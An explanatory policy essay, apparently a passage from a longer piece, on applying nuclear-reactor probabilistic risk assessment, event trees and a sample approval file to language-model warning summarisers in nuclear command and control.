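Saltini and Pan want governments to go beyond promises of human control and agree on a limit to the risk of accidental launch. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. Early American rules mainly required reactor operators to install particular safety features. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 instead traced the sequences of failures that could release radiation and estimated how likely each was, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

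By 1986 the American nuclear regulator had set a goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Setting a goal gives operators more freedom to choose how to meet it. The regulator illustrates this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one accidental launch per 10 million years. Engineers would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches each time a safeguard could stop it. In one of Saltini and Pan's examples, AI generates false threat data. Other systems might correct the data, or officers might check the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data could lead to a recommendation to strike.

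In 1979 and 1980, American command posts held about 98 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats. Suppose a language model for summarising warnings had summarised each one and reported a nonexistent threat in 1 per cent of its summaries, a rate invented for illustration. It would have reported a nonexistent threat about once a year.

| Step | Chance | How often events get this far | Source of the estimate |
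|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a threat | 1% of summaries | Once a year | Simulated warnings |
| An automatic check misses it | 1 in 100 | Once in 100 years | Planted errors |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 20 | Once in 2,000 years | Planted errors |
| A leader orders a strike because of it | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 2 million years | Guesswork |

The result is five times Saltini and Pan's limit and covers only one kind of error. A full assessment would add up the results for every fault that could lead to a launch.

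The figures also assume that officers are equally careful whether or not an automatic check has passed the summary. If they trusted the check and missed half of the errors it let through, the final figure would be once in 200,000 years, which is ten times as often. To measure how many they would miss, testers would have to give officers summaries containing errors that the automatic check had missed.

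The last row is the hardest to estimate. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining long records of failed pumps and valves. There is no such record of presidents receiving convincing false warnings. We can't determine the total from experience alone either. At the 95 per cent confidence level, about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch would rule out only an annual rate above roughly 4 per cent (3 ÷ 80). It would take some 30 million years without a launch to show that the rate was below 1 in 10 million.

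An adversary makes the estimates even less reliable because, unlike a mechanical fault in a pump, an attack can be deliberately timed. An attacker may wait for a night when one of the radars is out of service.

Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They write that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, which is why regulators still require several layers of protection. They also concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Drawing the tree forces a proposer to name every safeguard, but a figure such as "once in 2 million years" can create false confidence as easily as the phrase "human in the loop" can. The file should therefore show which numbers came from tests and which are guesses.

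A limit on accidental launches covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Software that dismissed every warning and blocked every order would meet that limit, so an approver also needs a limit on missed attacks and undelivered orders.

### Comparing AI with something simpler

Event trees are more useful for comparing two tools than for predicting when a nuclear war would happen. Suppose rule-based software filling in a fixed template would report a false threat once in ten years, usually because it received bad data. With the same safeguards, one of its false reports would get past the officers once in 20,000 years, compared with once in 2,000 years for the language model.

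The model is ten times worse than the template whether a leader would act on one false warning in ten or one in a million, because the guess in the last row applies equally to both tools. This holds only if leaders react to both kinds of report in the same way. They might find fluent prose more persuasive than a template, which would make the model more than ten times worse.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler upgrades. That comparison should use the same test cases for each option and include options that aren't software, such as another officer on the shift or a better display.

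AI will sometimes do better than the existing system, as it might with a filter that only labels doubtful missile tracks. The proposer should have to show a clear advantage, because people have at least studied the existing system's past failures.

### Who should judge the evidence

Under the Federation of American Scientists proposal, five organisations would write a standard risk framework together: STRATCOM, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the research agency DARPA, and two Pentagon offices responsible for policy and nuclear deterrence. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it. The framework could require tests for confabulation on realistic and possibly secret data, trials with operators under pressure, and simulated attacks on both the software and the people using it.

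The proposal would also add DARPA and the CDAO to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs in the nuclear arsenal. The reason given is that the council lacks members who focus on AI. The 2026 roundtable similarly found that policymakers often did not understand the models, and that developers often did not understand nuclear operations.

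The proposal's main weakness is STRATCOM's double role. STRATCOM has to take part because it knows how officers would use a tool. But it also runs nuclear operations, assesses missile threats and wants more AI, so it would be judging tools it had asked for. A separate team should run the final tests and have the power to stop an approval. The proposal also doesn't say what results would be good enough. Without a pass mark, the military could receive a thorough report on a dangerous tool and still install it.

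Some of these safeguards may already exist in the classified certification rules that Hays mentions.

### An approval file for a warning summariser

Writing a short file can make the proposer state a tool's purpose and limits before anyone becomes attached to the tool. This one covers the use of one language model for two jobs. The pass marks are suggestions.

| | During a live warning | In a report afterwards |
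|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Condense sensor and intelligence messages for officers assessing a possible attack | Draft an account of a false alarm once the incident is over |
| **Simpler alternative** | Rule-based software fills in a template | An officer writes the account from the logs |
| **Worst outcome** | A false summary contributes to a nuclear strike, or officers miss a real attack | A false account hides a fault that later causes another alarm |
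| **Tests** | No invented or missing launches in 3,000 simulated warnings; officers catch 95% of planted errors in the time available; better results than the template | No more errors than officers make in accounts of 300 real or simulated incidents; reviewers catch planted omissions |
| **Fallback** | The template and direct sensor displays, with regular practice without the model | An officer writes the account |
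| **Limits on connections** | A one-way feed of data in; no means of changing the alert level, calling a conference or sending a message | An isolated computer outside the warning room; staff copy the logs across after the incident |
| **Monitoring** | Auditors compare every summary with the original messages after each shift | A second officer checks each report against the logs and records corrections |
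| **Grounds for withdrawal** | One invented or missing launch, an untested change to the model, or a fall in officers' unaided scores | More errors than officers make, an untested change, or any use during a live warning |
| **Verdict** | Refuse | Approve for one year |

The live version fails mainly because it does little more than the template, which is too small a benefit to justify its risk. Even after 3,000 test runs without an error, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would still be possible. At the 1979–80 rate of conferences, that would mean about one flawed summary every ten years. No public law or pledge clearly forbids the live version, so the approver has to refuse it on the evidence.

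That verdict could change if, in a realistic trial, officers with the model recognised more false alarms than officers with the template, without missing more simulated attacks. The approver would then have a real benefit to weigh. A higher score on a general test of summarising would not be enough to change it.

The approved version could still become dangerous through what the roundtable called function creep. During a confusing alarm, an officer who likes the model's incident reports might try giving it the live messages. Keeping the model on an isolated computer in another room makes this slow and easy to notice. The one-year limit means somebody has to examine how staff have actually used the model before they can continue. If the military later wants the model in the warning room, it should have to open a new file, because a good record on finished incidents is weak evidence of how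 officers would use its summaries when missiles appear to be on the way.
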